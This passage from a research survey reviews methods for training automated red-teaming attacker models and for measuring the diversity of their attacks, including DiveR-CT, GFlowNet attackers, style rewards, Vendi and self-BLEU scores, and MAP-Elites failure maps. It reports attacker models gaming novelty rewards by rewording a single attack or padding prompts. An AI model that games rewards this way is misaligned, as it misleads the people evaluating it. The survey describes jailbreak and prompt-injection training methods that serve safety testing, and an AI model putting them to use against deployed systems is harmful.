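Tests of the separate terms support keeping a memory of past prompts. The entropy bonus alone barely increased variety, and sampling more randomly also fell well short of the full method. Adding the wording reward increased variety in both wording and meaning.

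The researchers then attacked Llama 2 7B Chat, which had a published toxicity rate of 0% on a standard set of prompts, and found 196 prompts whose answers the judge called toxic. But the four examples in the main text are innocuous questions to which the target politely objects. In one, it says that the user cannot become a doctor because the user is a language model. The judge gave this answer a 94% probability of being toxic. The target's instructions told it to explain why a question made no sense, so the judge was probably wrong about some of the 196.

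### Novelty that fades as the history grows

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a problem with the meaning reward, which compares each new prompt with everything the attacker has written. The paper treats the reward as an average over that history, and one more prompt hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands. (Hong and colleagues' printed formula adds up the similarities, but they also say the term lies between 0 and 1, which fits an average better.)

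Suppose the history holds 400,000 prompts and the attacker finds an unusual prompt whose average similarity to them is 0.1. If the attacker then writes an exact copy, the average similarity rises to only 0.100002. It would take 50,000 copies to raise it to 0.2. Until then, each copy earns nearly the full novelty reward for meaning.

Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that if, after t prompts, the next one is nearly identical to the last, the reward changes by between (ε − 2)/(t + 1) and ε/(t + 1), where ε is close to zero. Both limits approach zero as t grows, an effect they call novelty stagnation. The wording reward avoids this problem because it compares each prompt with its closest match among earlier ones, so it detects an exact copy immediately. Together, the two terms can reward an attacker for repeatedly rewording one unusual idea.

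Their remedy is to compare each prompt with only its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. Once the history contains 16 copies of a prompt, all of that prompt's nearest neighbours are copies, and the reward is at its minimum.

DiveR-CT also changes the role of success. The researchers see little reason to prefer an answer with a toxicity score of 0.96 to one with 0.83, since the scores come from an imperfect classifier. The attacker therefore maximises novelty on the condition that the average toxicity score reaches a chosen level, such as 0.7. In simplified form, it maximises

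N(x) − λ × (0.7 − R(y)),

where N(x) combines the novelty rewards, the entropy bonus and the divergence penalty. The weight λ changes during training, rising when the average score falls below 0.7 and falling when the attacker meets the target level. Readability becomes a similar condition. Because the condition applies to the average, some prompts may still fail.

In the main experiment, the attacker and target were copies of the same GPT-2 chatbot, and each attacker wrote 512,000 prompts. The researchers adjusted the settings so that the methods had similar success rates, because variety is easier to achieve with weaker attacks. The results below are averages of three runs. Higher diversity scores mean more varied prompts. The last column gives the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different prompts.

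| Method | Success rate | Diversity of wording | Average distance in meaning | Vendi score for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 89% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity-driven | 87% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT | 87% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT | 69% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity-driven | 44% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
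| DiveR-CT | 49% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

Curiosity-driven training had already produced most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. DiveR-CT clearly raises the Vendi score further, but at the highest success rate its advantage in average distance is smaller than the uncertainty.

It is less clear how much of this gain comes from fixing stagnation. When Zhao and colleagues replaced DiveR-CT's 16-neighbour reward with the old one, which compares each prompt with the whole history, average distance in meaning rose from 0.39 to 0.41. The Vendi score fell only from 0.123 to 0.117, a difference within the margin of error. The old reward is based directly on average distance, which may explain the rise. Adding the 16-neighbour reward to curiosity-driven training helped more, raising the Vendi score from 0.083 to 0.102 at a similar success rate. DiveR-CT still did better, so making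 success a condition seems to matter as well.

The adjustable weight was most useful against stronger targets. When the curiosity-driven attacker was run with its standard settings, its success rate dropped sharply against Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, as one would expect if novelty had come to outweigh success. DiveR-CT kept both its success rate and its variety. The judge was again unreliable, though. It gave a toxicity score of 99% to a sarcastic remark about zombies, which was counted as a failure of Llama 2.

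### Setting the goals before training the attacker

In the methods above, the attacker must find both a harm to aim for and a way to achieve it. OpenAI, which later built GPT-Red, separated these two tasks in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024).

First, a language model produces a long list of goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting a dataset of human attacks. Each goal comes with an example attack, which need not work, and a criterion for success. If the goal were to make the target recommend daily exercise, the criterion would be whether its answer does so. Another language model judges whether the answer meets the criterion, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes the reward. This lets the attacker train on goals that no general toxicity classifier could judge.

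The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal, five during training. Before each new attempt, it sees its earlier attempts and whether they succeeded. The full reward is a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_style × R_length.

R_example is higher when the first attack resembles the example for its goal, which keeps attacks on different goals distinct. R_style applies from the second attempt on and rewards an approach that differs from earlier ones. R_length discourages long attacks. Multiplying the terms makes it harder for the attacker to earn a high reward by scoring well on one and poorly on the others.

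Ordinary embeddings would not work well for R_style, because they make two attacks on the same goal look similar even if their methods differ. R_style therefore removes the part that concerns the goal, by subtracting the part of each new attack's embedding that lies along the directions spanned by the example attacks in the batch. For example, if embeddings had only two dimensions, one for the goal and one for style, the attacks (3, 1) and (3, −1) would have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Removing the goal dimension leaves 1 and −1, whose similarity is −1.

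With φ_style for what remains of the embedding, the reward for attempt T is

R_style = 1 − max over t < T of sim(φ_style(x_t), φ_style(x_T)),

where sim is cosine similarity (the researchers then rescale the result). An attack thus counts as new if it differs in style from the most similar earlier attempt at the same goal. The attacker loses nothing if it uses the same five styles for every other goal.

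The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training. For the jailbreak experiments, the researchers used 5,000 goals for training and 654 for testing, with a moderation model as the final judge. The results are averages over three trained attackers and ten attempts per goal.

| Method | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
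| Untrained attacker with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals, one attempt in training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Separate goals, several attempts, style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The method with separate goals produced more varied attacks than curiosity-driven training and had a higher average success rate. However, the curiosity-driven attackers' success rates varied so much (the margin was 42 percentage points) that their average means little.

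However, the attacks mostly did not meet their goals. For jailbreaks, the success reward was the average of the moderation score and the goal's criterion, and the attackers learned to raise the moderation score. The attacker trained with one attempt per goal met the criterion 15% of the time, and those trained with several attempts met it only 3% of the time. In a separate test with one run per version, the reward for resembling the example increased variety, but the goal criterion did not. A long list of goals therefore does not mean that the attacker has tested the target on all of them.

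This problem did not arise with indirect prompt injection, where the attack hides in a web page or a tool's output, because the goal's criterion was the only measure of success. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time, and the attacker with several attempts succeeded 42% of the time. Adding the style reward increased style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62 but lowered the success rate to 35%. The researchers could not test ordinary or curiosity-driven training on this task because both need a general judge.

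### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another approach changes what training aims for. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the attacker with the highest average reward. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(x) = R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts.

If only three prompts exist, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, an attacker that maximises reward always writes the first. A perfectly trained GFlowNet writes each prompt in proportion to its reward, so it writes them 45%, 40% and 15% of the time. It keeps writing the second and third prompts even though no term in its objective rewards novelty directly.

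Training compares the two sides of the equation for individual prompts and reduces the squared difference

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))².

Training can use prompts from a store of earlier successes as well as the attacker's latest output, so it can bring back an attack that the attacker has stopped writing. In theory, this method is similar to ordinary reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty, whose solution also samples prompts in proportion to a quantity, but uses π_ref(x) × exp(R(x)/β) in place of R(x). In practice, the two differ in how training uses old prompts and how strongly the chosen reward favours the best ones.

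*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) applied this approach to attacker models, adding a second phase of training to smooth the result. The study found that earlier methods either collapsed or produced weak attacks, even when they explicitly rewarded novelty. Attacks from the new method worked on a wide range of targets, with and without safety training, and often transferred from one target to another.

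Proportional sampling can still cover kinds of failure unevenly, because the proportions apply to individual prompts. If one weakness can be triggered by 1,000 wordings and another by 10, all with the same reward, a perfect GFlowNet would use about 99% of its attempts on the first. A vast number of weak prompts can also outweigh a few strong ones unless the strong ones receive much higher rewards.

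Zhao and colleagues object that the method depends on its starting data. They report that it began with 3,003 harmful prompts from existing datasets, and argue that it gives the attacker no incentive to search for kinds of attack it hasn't already learned. A GFlowNet has to learn an attack's reward before it can sample that attack in proportion to the reward.

Training can also fail to make the attacker sample prompts in proportion to their rewards. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, describe GFlowNets as prone to instability and to mode collapse, which they are supposed to prevent and which noisy scores from the judge make worse. One cause is that the attacker must estimate Z, the sum of the rewards of all prompts, because it can't be computed directly. Kwon and colleagues avoid this by comparing prompts in pairs. For any two prompts, π(x)/π(x′) should equal R(x)/R(x′),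 and Z cancels out. They also filter noisy rewards and add a term that keeps the attacker from settling on gibberish. They report that these changes produce better and more varied attacks.

### Training attackers for named cells

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) combined a GFlowNet with a grid like Rainbow Teaming's. They argue that prompts that differ in wording or embedding may not differ in attack strategy, so they reward the attacker for producing a named combination of risk category and attack style. With 14 categories and 11 styles, the grid has 154 cells.

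In each training step, the program picks a cell and tells the attacker which category and style to use. The reward is the average, over the target's answers, of

P(category | prompt, answer) × P(style | prompt) × R(prompt, answer),

where R is the judge's probability that the answer is unsafe and the other two factors are the probabilities that the attack belongs in the requested cell. Llama Guard 3 supplies the score for harm and the category, and a general language model identifies the style. Suppose that an attack almost always works, with R at 0.95, and has the right category with a probability of 0.9, but the style judge gives it only a 0.1 chance of being role play. It earns 0.09. A weaker attack with R at 0.70 and a 0.8 chance of the right style earns 0.50. Unlike Rainbow Teaming, this method therefore penalises prompts that do not match their labels.

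The method trains four attackers, each on its own set of styles. Every 400 steps, it checks which styles each attacker produces most and reassigns the styles accordingly. The researchers divide the work by style because an attack style usually transfers easily from one risk category to another.

Each cell also has its own store of past attacks for training. The earlier GFlowNet method kept a single store and rejected prompts that were too close to existing ones in wording or embedding. Wang and colleagues point out that the right threshold is hard to choose. Separate stores protect rare styles, since strong attacks in one cell cannot push out weaker ones in another. When a cell is full, however, a new prompt replaces the least harmful one, even if the new prompt resembles the others.

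The attackers were GPT-2 models, and the targets ranged from GPT-2 and open models such as Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat. The researchers report improvements of 26% in QD-score and 28% in cell coverage over earlier methods, including an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the GFlowNet attacker. Coverage here counts every cell that holds a prompt, whether or not the prompt succeeded. The comparison also favours the new method, because only its attackers had trained to fill these cells. The results show that naming the cells in the reward helps attackers fill them, but not that the attackers found more weaknesses outside the named cells.

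### When new wording passes for a new attack

All of these rewards use a proxy for the difference between attacks, and an attacker can learn to exploit it. The simplest way is to keep the same attack and change the words. Beutel and colleagues saw their attackers add arbitrary text, which made the prompts count as more diverse although the attacks were much the same, so their reward penalizes length.

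Hong and colleagues discourage rewording by rewarding prompts that differ in meaning, since a paraphrase should have a similar embedding to the original. But a new topic also changes the meaning, so the attacker can earn this reward by using an old trick on a new subject. Against Dolly, their attacker sometimes wrote unfinished sentences, which Dolly tended to complete when it should have treated them as instructions. Such prompts can differ widely in topic and wording while exploiting the same weakness. When Beutel and colleagues ran the curiosity-driven method on GPT-4 Turbo, they found the attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye". Their version compared prompts with only the last ten batches, so a growing history cannot explain the uniformity.

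DiveR-CT penalises repetition more heavily, but it measures meaning with the same kind of embedding and misses the same kinds of repetition. Zhao and colleagues note that their attacker often used phrases asking for humour, satire or sarcasm. The attacks covered a wide range of subjects, but many shared one framing.

Beutel and colleagues' style reward removes the goal from the embedding so that a change of topic doesn't count as novelty. The embedding still reflects tone as well as tactics. In their published prompt-injection examples, the later attempts often add slang or a casual sign-off to much the same request. These attacks are new in style, but a defence against one might well stop the others.

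The GFlowNet attacker has no novelty reward to exploit, and the filter on its store of past attacks removes close copies. But a paraphrase different enough to pass the filter still counts as a separate prompt and receives its own share of the attacker's output.

Wang and colleagues go furthest in separating strategy from wording, because a paraphrase earns nothing extra if it stays in the same cell. But their list of styles includes slang, misspellings, technical terms and uncommon dialects, which are mainly changes of wording. Rewriting a successful request in dialect therefore counts as a different kind of attack. This is correct if the target's safety training fails specifically on dialect, but not if the original request already worked for some other reason. None of these rewards distinguishes the two cases, because they are based on comparisons of prompts and answers, with no test of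 why the target failed.

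## How diversity is measured

Researchers also use the measures behind novelty rewards to grade finished sets of attacks. If a measure serves as both reward and grade, a high grade may only show that the training worked. This may be why DiveR-CT's average distance in meaning rose when Zhao and colleagues rewarded the attacker for distance from its whole history, even though the three other diversity measures fell. The choice of measure can therefore determine which method appears more diverse.

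### Shared word sequences

Self-BLEU measures how much the prompts in a set repeat each other's wording. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation. For word sequences of a given length, BLEU(x, V) is roughly the share of the sequences in text x that also occur in at least one text of the reference set V. (The full score also limits the credit for repeated sequences and penalises short texts.) Self-BLEU compares each prompt with all the others and takes the average:

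self-BLEU(V) = (1/n) × Σ BLEU(x, V without x), summed over the n prompts x in V.

A high self-BLEU score means the prompts are alike. Some papers, including those by Zhao and colleagues and Hong and colleagues, report one minus self-BLEU, so that higher values mean more variety.

The harmless requests "Tell me a story about a dragon" and "Tell me a story about a castle" share five of their six two-word sequences, a match of 83%. "Write some fiction featuring dragons" asks for much the same thing as the first request but shares no two-word sequence with it, so the match is zero. Self-BLEU therefore treats a change of subject within the same wording as repetition, and a paraphrase as variety.

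The length of the sequences also affects the score. Zhao and colleagues average over sequences of two to five words. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses only single words, so its score depends on vocabulary and hardly at all on word order. Values from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

### Why the number of prompts matters

Self-BLEU tends to rise as a set grows, even if the new prompts are just as varied as the old ones. Each prompt is compared with more texts, so more of its word sequences match by chance. Suppose a two-word sequence has a 1% chance of occurring in any other prompt. In a set of 10 prompts, the chance that at least one of the other nine contains it is about 9%. In a set of 100 it is 63%, and in a set of 1,000 it is almost 100%. A method that finds more successful attacks can therefore look more repetitive just because its set is larger.

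The usual correction is to compare samples of the same size. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, define a fixed-size version:

self-BLEU⁽ᵏ⁾(V) = the average of self-BLEU(W) over all subsets W of k prompts from V.

There are usually far too many subsets to check, so they estimate the average from 100 random ones. Hong and colleagues do the same with subsets of 100 prompts. Lee and colleagues also make the measure part of the search, which aims to find as many failures as possible with a fixed number of queries while keeping self-BLEU⁽ᵏ⁾ below a chosen limit.

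Without this correction, comparisons can mislead. In the JailbreakBench test described earlier, Samvelyan and colleagues report a self-BLEU of 0.51 for Rainbow Teaming and 0.74 for PAIR with the same mutator. PAIR had produced twice as many prompts, so some of the gap comes from the difference in sample size unless the researchers equalised the samples.

However, subsampling makes rare attacks very hard to detect. If one attack among 10,000 is unlike all the rest, a random subset of 100 has a 1% chance of including it, and there is a 37% chance that none of 100 such subsets includes it. The corrected score also does not reflect the number of attacks, so 100 attacks and 10,000 attacks with the same mix of wording score about the same.

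Researchers must also decide which prompts to include when they measure diversity. Hong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues count only successful attacks, so an attacker can't score well with varied failures. But it can still score well with a few lucky successes that differ from each other. In one of Hong and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning's most harmful results were few but very diverse in meaning. Hong and colleagues also draw on prompts from all of training, so an attacker that collapses near the end can still get credit for its early variety.

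### Distance in meaning

To compare meaning, researchers use the prompts' embeddings. The mean cosine distance of a set is

D = 1 − the average of cos(e_i, e_j) over all pairs of different prompts,

where e_i is the embedding of prompt i. The papers' printed formulas need some care. The one in Zhao and colleagues' appendix divides the sum of similarities by the number of prompts, not the number of pairs. For 1,000 prompts with an average similarity of 0.6, it would give about −598. Their reported values lie between 0 and 1, so they presumably used a true average.

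Embeddings can detect a paraphrase that self-BLEU misses, but the average distance between prompts is a poor guide to how they are arranged. For example, if 100 prompts form two groups of 50, with identical prompts within each group and completely dissimilar prompts across groups (a distance of 1), the average distance is about 0.5. A set of 100 prompts with a distance of exactly 0.5 between any two has about the same average, even though it contains 100 different prompts instead of two.

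### The Vendi score

The Vendi score separates these two cases. It starts from a table, or matrix, of similarities between all pairs of prompts, with every entry divided by the number of prompts n. The matrix has n eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_n, which add up to 1 and describe how the set's variation is divided among independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i).

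If all the prompts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If every prompt is completely different from the others, each eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. The score is therefore an effective number of different prompts. In the example above, the two groups of 50 have a Vendi score of 2, while the 100 prompts that are all half-similar have a score of about 19.

By this definition, the score can't be lower than 1, but the values that Zhao and colleagues report are all below 1. They calculated the score on samples of 1,000 prompts, so they probably divided it by 1,000. If so, DiveR-CT's attacks at a success rate of 69% were equivalent to about 964 different prompts when compared by word sequences and about 123 when compared by embeddings. The effective number depends on the similarity measure and misses any differences that the measure ignores.

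Even two measures of wording can rank methods differently. At this success rate, DiveR-CT had a much higher Vendi score for word sequences than curiosity-driven training, 0.964 against 0.559. But a slightly smaller share of its three-word sequences were unique, 0.648 against 0.673.

### Counting by category

If someone has already sorted the attacks into kinds, such as risk categories or attack styles, two indices from ecology can describe how evenly the attacks are spread. With p_i as the share of attacks that belong to kind i, they are

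Shannon index: H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Simpson index: 1 − Σ p_i².

The Shannon index is zero if all attacks are of one kind and highest if every kind has an equal share. Its exponential, exp(H), is the effective number of kinds. The Simpson index, in this form, is the chance that two attacks drawn at random, with replacement, are of different kinds. (Some authors use the name for Σ p_i², the chance that they are of the same kind.)

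Both indices ignore differences within a category and treat any two categories as equally different, so a misspelled request counts as no closer to a request in slang than to an elaborate role play. Both also depend on how the categories are chosen, since splitting one in two can raise both indices even if no attacks are added.

The Vendi score equals exp(H), where H is the Shannon index, if prompts of the same kind count as identical and prompts of different kinds as wholly dissimilar, because the nonzero eigenvalues are then the shares p_i. In this case, the mean cosine distance equals the share of pairs that differ in kind. The table shows the Vendi score and the mean cosine distance for four sets of 100 prompts.

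| Prompts of each kind | Number of kinds | Vendi score | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 99 and 1 | 2 | 1.06 | 2% |
| 90, and 10 kinds with 1 each | 11 | 1.74 | 19% |
| 50 and 50 | 2 | 2.00 | 51% |

For the even split, both eigenvalues are 0.5, the entropy is log 2 and the Vendi score is 2. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 50 × 50 = 2,500 (51%) contain one prompt of each kind. For the 99/1 split, the entropy is −0.99 log 0.99 − 0.01 log 0.01 = 0.056, the Vendi score is 1.06, and only 99 pairs (2%) contain one prompt of each kind.

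If the single odd prompt in the 99/1 set makes the target reveal private data while the other 99 draw mild insults, finding that prompt may be the most important result of the campaign, but it raises the Vendi score only from 1.00 to 1.06. In the third row, a search that found 11 kinds of failure scores lower than one that found two, because 90 of its prompts were of the same kind.

This happens because the measures weight each kind by how often the attacker wrote it. That share reflects the attacker's habits and does not measure how harmful a failure is or how often users will trigger it. If the researchers deleted duplicates first, the 99/1 set would shrink to two prompts and score 2, the same as the even split. A plain count of kinds registers rare discoveries better, although it depends entirely on the rule for grouping prompts into kinds. Kinds that appear only once also matter when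 estimating how many remain unseen, which needs a different calculation.

### When more full cells mean less variety

Samvelyan and colleagues tested Rainbow Teaming with and without its similarity filter, which rejects a new prompt if its BLEU score against its parent is above 0.6. They ran each version three times and evaluated the final archives on several measures. Higher values mean more repetition on every measure except the success rate.

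| Measure | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word embeddings) | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence) | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

The compression ratio measures how much gzip, a standard compression program, can shrink the text. Repetitive text shrinks more. Without the filter, the archive shrank to less than a sixth of its original size.

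Without the filter, the search filled about seven more cells with successful attacks, which raised strict cell coverage. But it did so by reusing effective prompts in several cells with few changes, so variety fell. A Shannon index over the cell labels would not have shown this fall, because each archive holds one prompt in each of 100 cells and the index is therefore at its maximum, log 100, regardless of the prompts' content.

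The filter improves scores on all four text measures, although part of the self-BLEU improvement is built in because the filter also uses BLEU. The researchers note that near-identical prompts can help find a failure mode that does not depend on the category. If one prompt works in 30 cells after small changes, the developer has learned something important about the target. The filter could hide this pattern because it can still let through attacks that exploit the same weakness in different words.

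### Wording, tactic, response and weakness

Attacks can differ in their wording, their tactic, the response they draw from the target, and the weakness they exploit. Attacks that differ in one of these ways may not differ in the others.

If a target's safety training works only in English, the same harmful request in French and in Swahili exploits the same gap, even though the two versions share almost no words. Conversely, two requests with nearly the same wording may work for different reasons. One may misspell a key term and evade a keyword filter, while the other may add a claim of authority that persuades the target that the user has permission.

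Self-BLEU measures variety in wording, while embeddings mostly capture variety in topic and tone. The Shannon and Simpson indices can measure variety in tactics if the categories are tactics and the labels are correct. Researchers can also apply any of these measures to the target's responses, but varied responses may come from a single attack. Hong and colleagues print nine examples from the attacker rewarded for varied responses. Eight are versions of one question, yet the responses range from relationship advice to an anatomical definition.

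The weakness an attack exploits matters most for a claim about coverage, and it is the hardest to measure because it lies inside the target. Researchers sometimes switch between levels without saying so. Lee and colleagues describe their goal as detecting diverse failure modes, but they limit self-BLEU, which measures similarity in wording. Their method could meet that limit by finding many paraphrases of attacks on one weakness.

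### What changed when an attack began to work

Deng and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, tried to better identify what causes a failure by comparing successful prompts with unsuccessful ones. Their method adds personas to RainbowPlus. The mutator rewrites a request the way a particular person, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor, might phrase it. In some versions the researchers wrote the personas, and in others a language model invented new ones during the search.

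For each successful prompt s_i, they find the failed prompt u_i with the closest embedding and subtract one embedding from the other:

a_i = e(s_i) − e(u_i).

They call a_i an attack embedding, and it is meant to capture the smallest change in meaning that turns a safe answer into an unsafe one. Their measure, Distance_Nearest, is the average distance between these changes:

Distance_Nearest = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ ‖a_i − a_j‖, summed over all pairs of successful prompts i < j.

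Suppose a simplified embedding has one dimension for topic and one for tactic. A successful prompt is at (3, 1) and its nearest failure is at (3, 0). On another topic, a successful prompt is at (−2, 1) and its nearest failure is at (−2, 0). The successful prompts are 5 apart, but the change from failure to success is (0, 1) in both cases. The distance between the changes is therefore zero, and the measure correctly treats the two successes as the same tactic used on different topics.

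In real data, the nearest failed prompt may differ in topic as well as tactic, especially if the search produced few failures nearby. It may also have failed by chance or because the judge made a mistake. Even if the two prompts differ only slightly, that difference may not be what caused the target to fail. To establish the cause, the researchers would have to change one feature at a time and test each version repeatedly.

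A companion measure, Distance_Seed, replaces the nearest failure with the original request, or seed, from which the search developed the attack. If two different seeds lead to exactly the same successful prompt, the changes from seed to prompt still differ, so two identical attacks register as diverse under this measure.

The researchers tested six targets, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives averages over all six, and higher values mean more variety.

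| Version | Success rate | 1 − self-BLEU | Distance_Nearest | Distance_Seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.592 | 0.923 | 1.697 |
| With political strategist | 21.0% | 0.553 | 0.858 | 1.632 |
| With historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 | 0.937 | 1.678 |
| With yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 | 0.923 | 1.697 |
| With generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 | 0.935 | 1.718 |
| With generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 | 0.980 | 1.762 |

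The yoga instructor persona made the vocabulary more varied but left both distance measures unchanged. The historical revisionist persona, which moves requests into earlier periods, made the vocabulary slightly less varied and raised Distance_Nearest a little. The new measures therefore add information self-BLEU lacks, though most of the differences are small. Deng and colleagues conclude that expert personas tend to narrow the attacks, but in these averages Distance_Nearest fell clearly for only one of the two fixed experts.

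They also suggest that details such as age, job and daily routine mainly increase diversity, while an explicit motive mainly increases success. Everyday details change the setting of a request without making it more likely to get past the target's safeguards. If so, a search can raise its diversity score by adding personal details without making the attacks more effective.

A simpler analysis in the same paper identifies words more typical of successful prompts than of failed ones. For RainbowPlus alone, most of the top ten terms concern historical settings, such as "historical figures" and "era". This suggests a dominant tactic that the diversity score of 0.592 does not show.

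### Checking the measures

The evidence for these measures comes largely from research on ordinary text. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work showing that cosine similarity between embeddings correlates with similarity in meaning. They also rely on Tevet and Berant's *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), which compared automatic diversity measures with human judgements and found that people were substantially better at judging diversity of content. The study did not examine attacks, where a change of tactic may matter more than a change of subject.

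The red-teaming studies described so far offer indirect evidence. Beutel and colleagues remarked informally that the curiosity-driven attacks looked fairly uniform to people. Shelar and Desell reviewed doubtful members of their groups by hand, but they checked whether prompts shared a topic, not a weakness.

Zhao and colleagues measured how closely generated attacks resembled an existing dataset of harmful questions, using the overlap in word sequences. Higher scores mean closer resemblance. At a success rate of 69%, DiveR-CT's attacks scored 0.070, compared with 0.040 for those of curiosity-driven training. But an untrained attacker that succeeded only 0.1% of the time scored 0.170, so resemblance to existing questions is a poor test of whether a set contains many effective kinds of attack.

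Researchers could directly test whether the automatic measures track weaknesses by taking pairs of successful attacks, some rated as similar and others as different. They would repair the target against one attack in each pair and see whether the other still worked. If the measures do track weaknesses, the repair should usually stop the other attack when the pair is rated similar, but not when it is rated different. The repair would have to be narrow, because a target that learns to refuse almost everything would block both attacks. None of the red-teaming studies discussed here reports such a test of its diversity scores, so a higher score is evidence of more varied text or labels, but only weak evidence that the search found more weaknesses.

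## What a filled archive shows about the input space

Archive-based searches can fill every cell of their grid, as Rainbow Teaming did. A full archive resembles a completed survey, and it is tempting to read it as one: the search has explored the ways of attacking the target, and the cells without failures are safe. That reading requires five premises:

1. The axes of the grid include the ways in which the target can fail.
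2. Each prompt really belongs in the cell that holds it.
3. One prompt can stand for all the others that belong in its cell.
4. A cell without a failure is safe, and not merely poorly searched.
5. The judge is right about which replies are failures.

If one of these is wrong, the archive may still hold useful examples, but a developer cannot use its cell coverage to judge how much of the input space the search has explored.

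### A map of three models

In 2026, researchers used MAP-Elites to chart what they call the "manifold of failure" in three language models: Meta's Llama-3-8B, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-5-Mini. Their grid had 625 cells, based on two features of the prompt, one of which was how strongly it invokes authority. Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the replies on a 0-to-1 scale covering ten categories of harm, and a score above 0.5 counted as a failure. The search had a budget of 15,000 queries.

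The researchers compared MAP-Elites with PAIR and two other attacks, TAP and GCG. TAP explores a branching tree of rewritten prompts. GCG optimises a string of tokens directly, which requires access to the target's internals. The cell counts below are the published percentages multiplied by 625.

| Target | Method | Cells filled | Cells with a failure | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MAP-Elites | 394 (63%) | 370 | 1.00 |
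| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 384 (61%) | 291 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | TAP | 261 (42%) | 255 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | GCG | 45 (7%) | 173 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MAP-Elites | 227 (36%) | 146 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PAIR | 395 (63%) | 73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TAP | 160 (26%) | 68 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GCG | 217 (35%) | 0 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5-Mini | MAP-Elites | 452 (72%) | 0 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5-Mini | PAIR | 366 (59%) | 0 | 0.50 |
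| GPT-5-Mini | TAP | 188 (30%) | 0 | 0.50 |

The row for GCG on Llama-3-8B cannot be right, because GCG filled only 45 cells and so cannot have found failures in 173. The 173 may count prompts instead of cells, or one of the figures may be a misprint. The other rows are consistent, and the comparisons below exclude this one.

MAP-Elites had its highest cell coverage on GPT-5-Mini, the only target where it found no failures. The researchers call this the ideal outcome, a model that is "well-covered but uniformly safe". On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled far more cells than MAP-Elites, but MAP-Elites found failures in twice as many cells.

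Coverage here measures how widely an attacker's prompts are spread over two features, and a harmless prompt counts as much as a successful attack. Both features describe the prompt, so a cell fills as soon as the search writes a prompt with its combination of features, however the target replies. The target's replies affect coverage only indirectly, by determining which prompts the search keeps and develops further. The 452 prompts stored for GPT-5-Mini would fill the same 452 cells if someone sent them to GPT-OSS-20B, where the search filled only 227. The researchers suggest that large parts of the grid are hard to reach through MAP-Elites' changes to prompts when GPT-OSS-20B is the target, but PAIR's result shows that at least 168 of the cells MAP-Elites left empty can be filled.

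The QD-score does not solve the problem. It is 213 for GPT-5-Mini, with no failures, and 166 for GPT-OSS-20B, with 146. (The researchers' text calls GPT-5-Mini's score the lowest of the three, but their own tables contradict this.)

### Where the axes come from

A search can explore a grid perfectly and still miss a weakness unrelated to the grid's axes. For example, if a target fails only when people write in a language other than English, and all the prompts are in English, every cell will look safe.

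Samvelyan and colleagues chose the axes for Rainbow Teaming by hand, starting from Llama Guard's risk categories and adding others. They also used Llama Guard to guide the search towards weak cells and as one of the two final judges. A type of harm missing from both Llama Guard's categories and the additions has no cell, and Llama Guard may not flag it either. The researchers list the fixed, predefined categories as a limitation and suggest that future versions could discover categories automatically.

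A short list written by experts draws on their knowledge of which attacks have worked before, keeps the grid small enough to search properly, and gives a result people can understand. But an axis may be irrelevant to why the target fails. For a cybersecurity test, Samvelyan and colleagues used ten categories of cyberattack and ten ranges of prompt length. If length doesn't affect whether the target fails, 100 successful cells amount to ten tests, each repeated at ten lengths.

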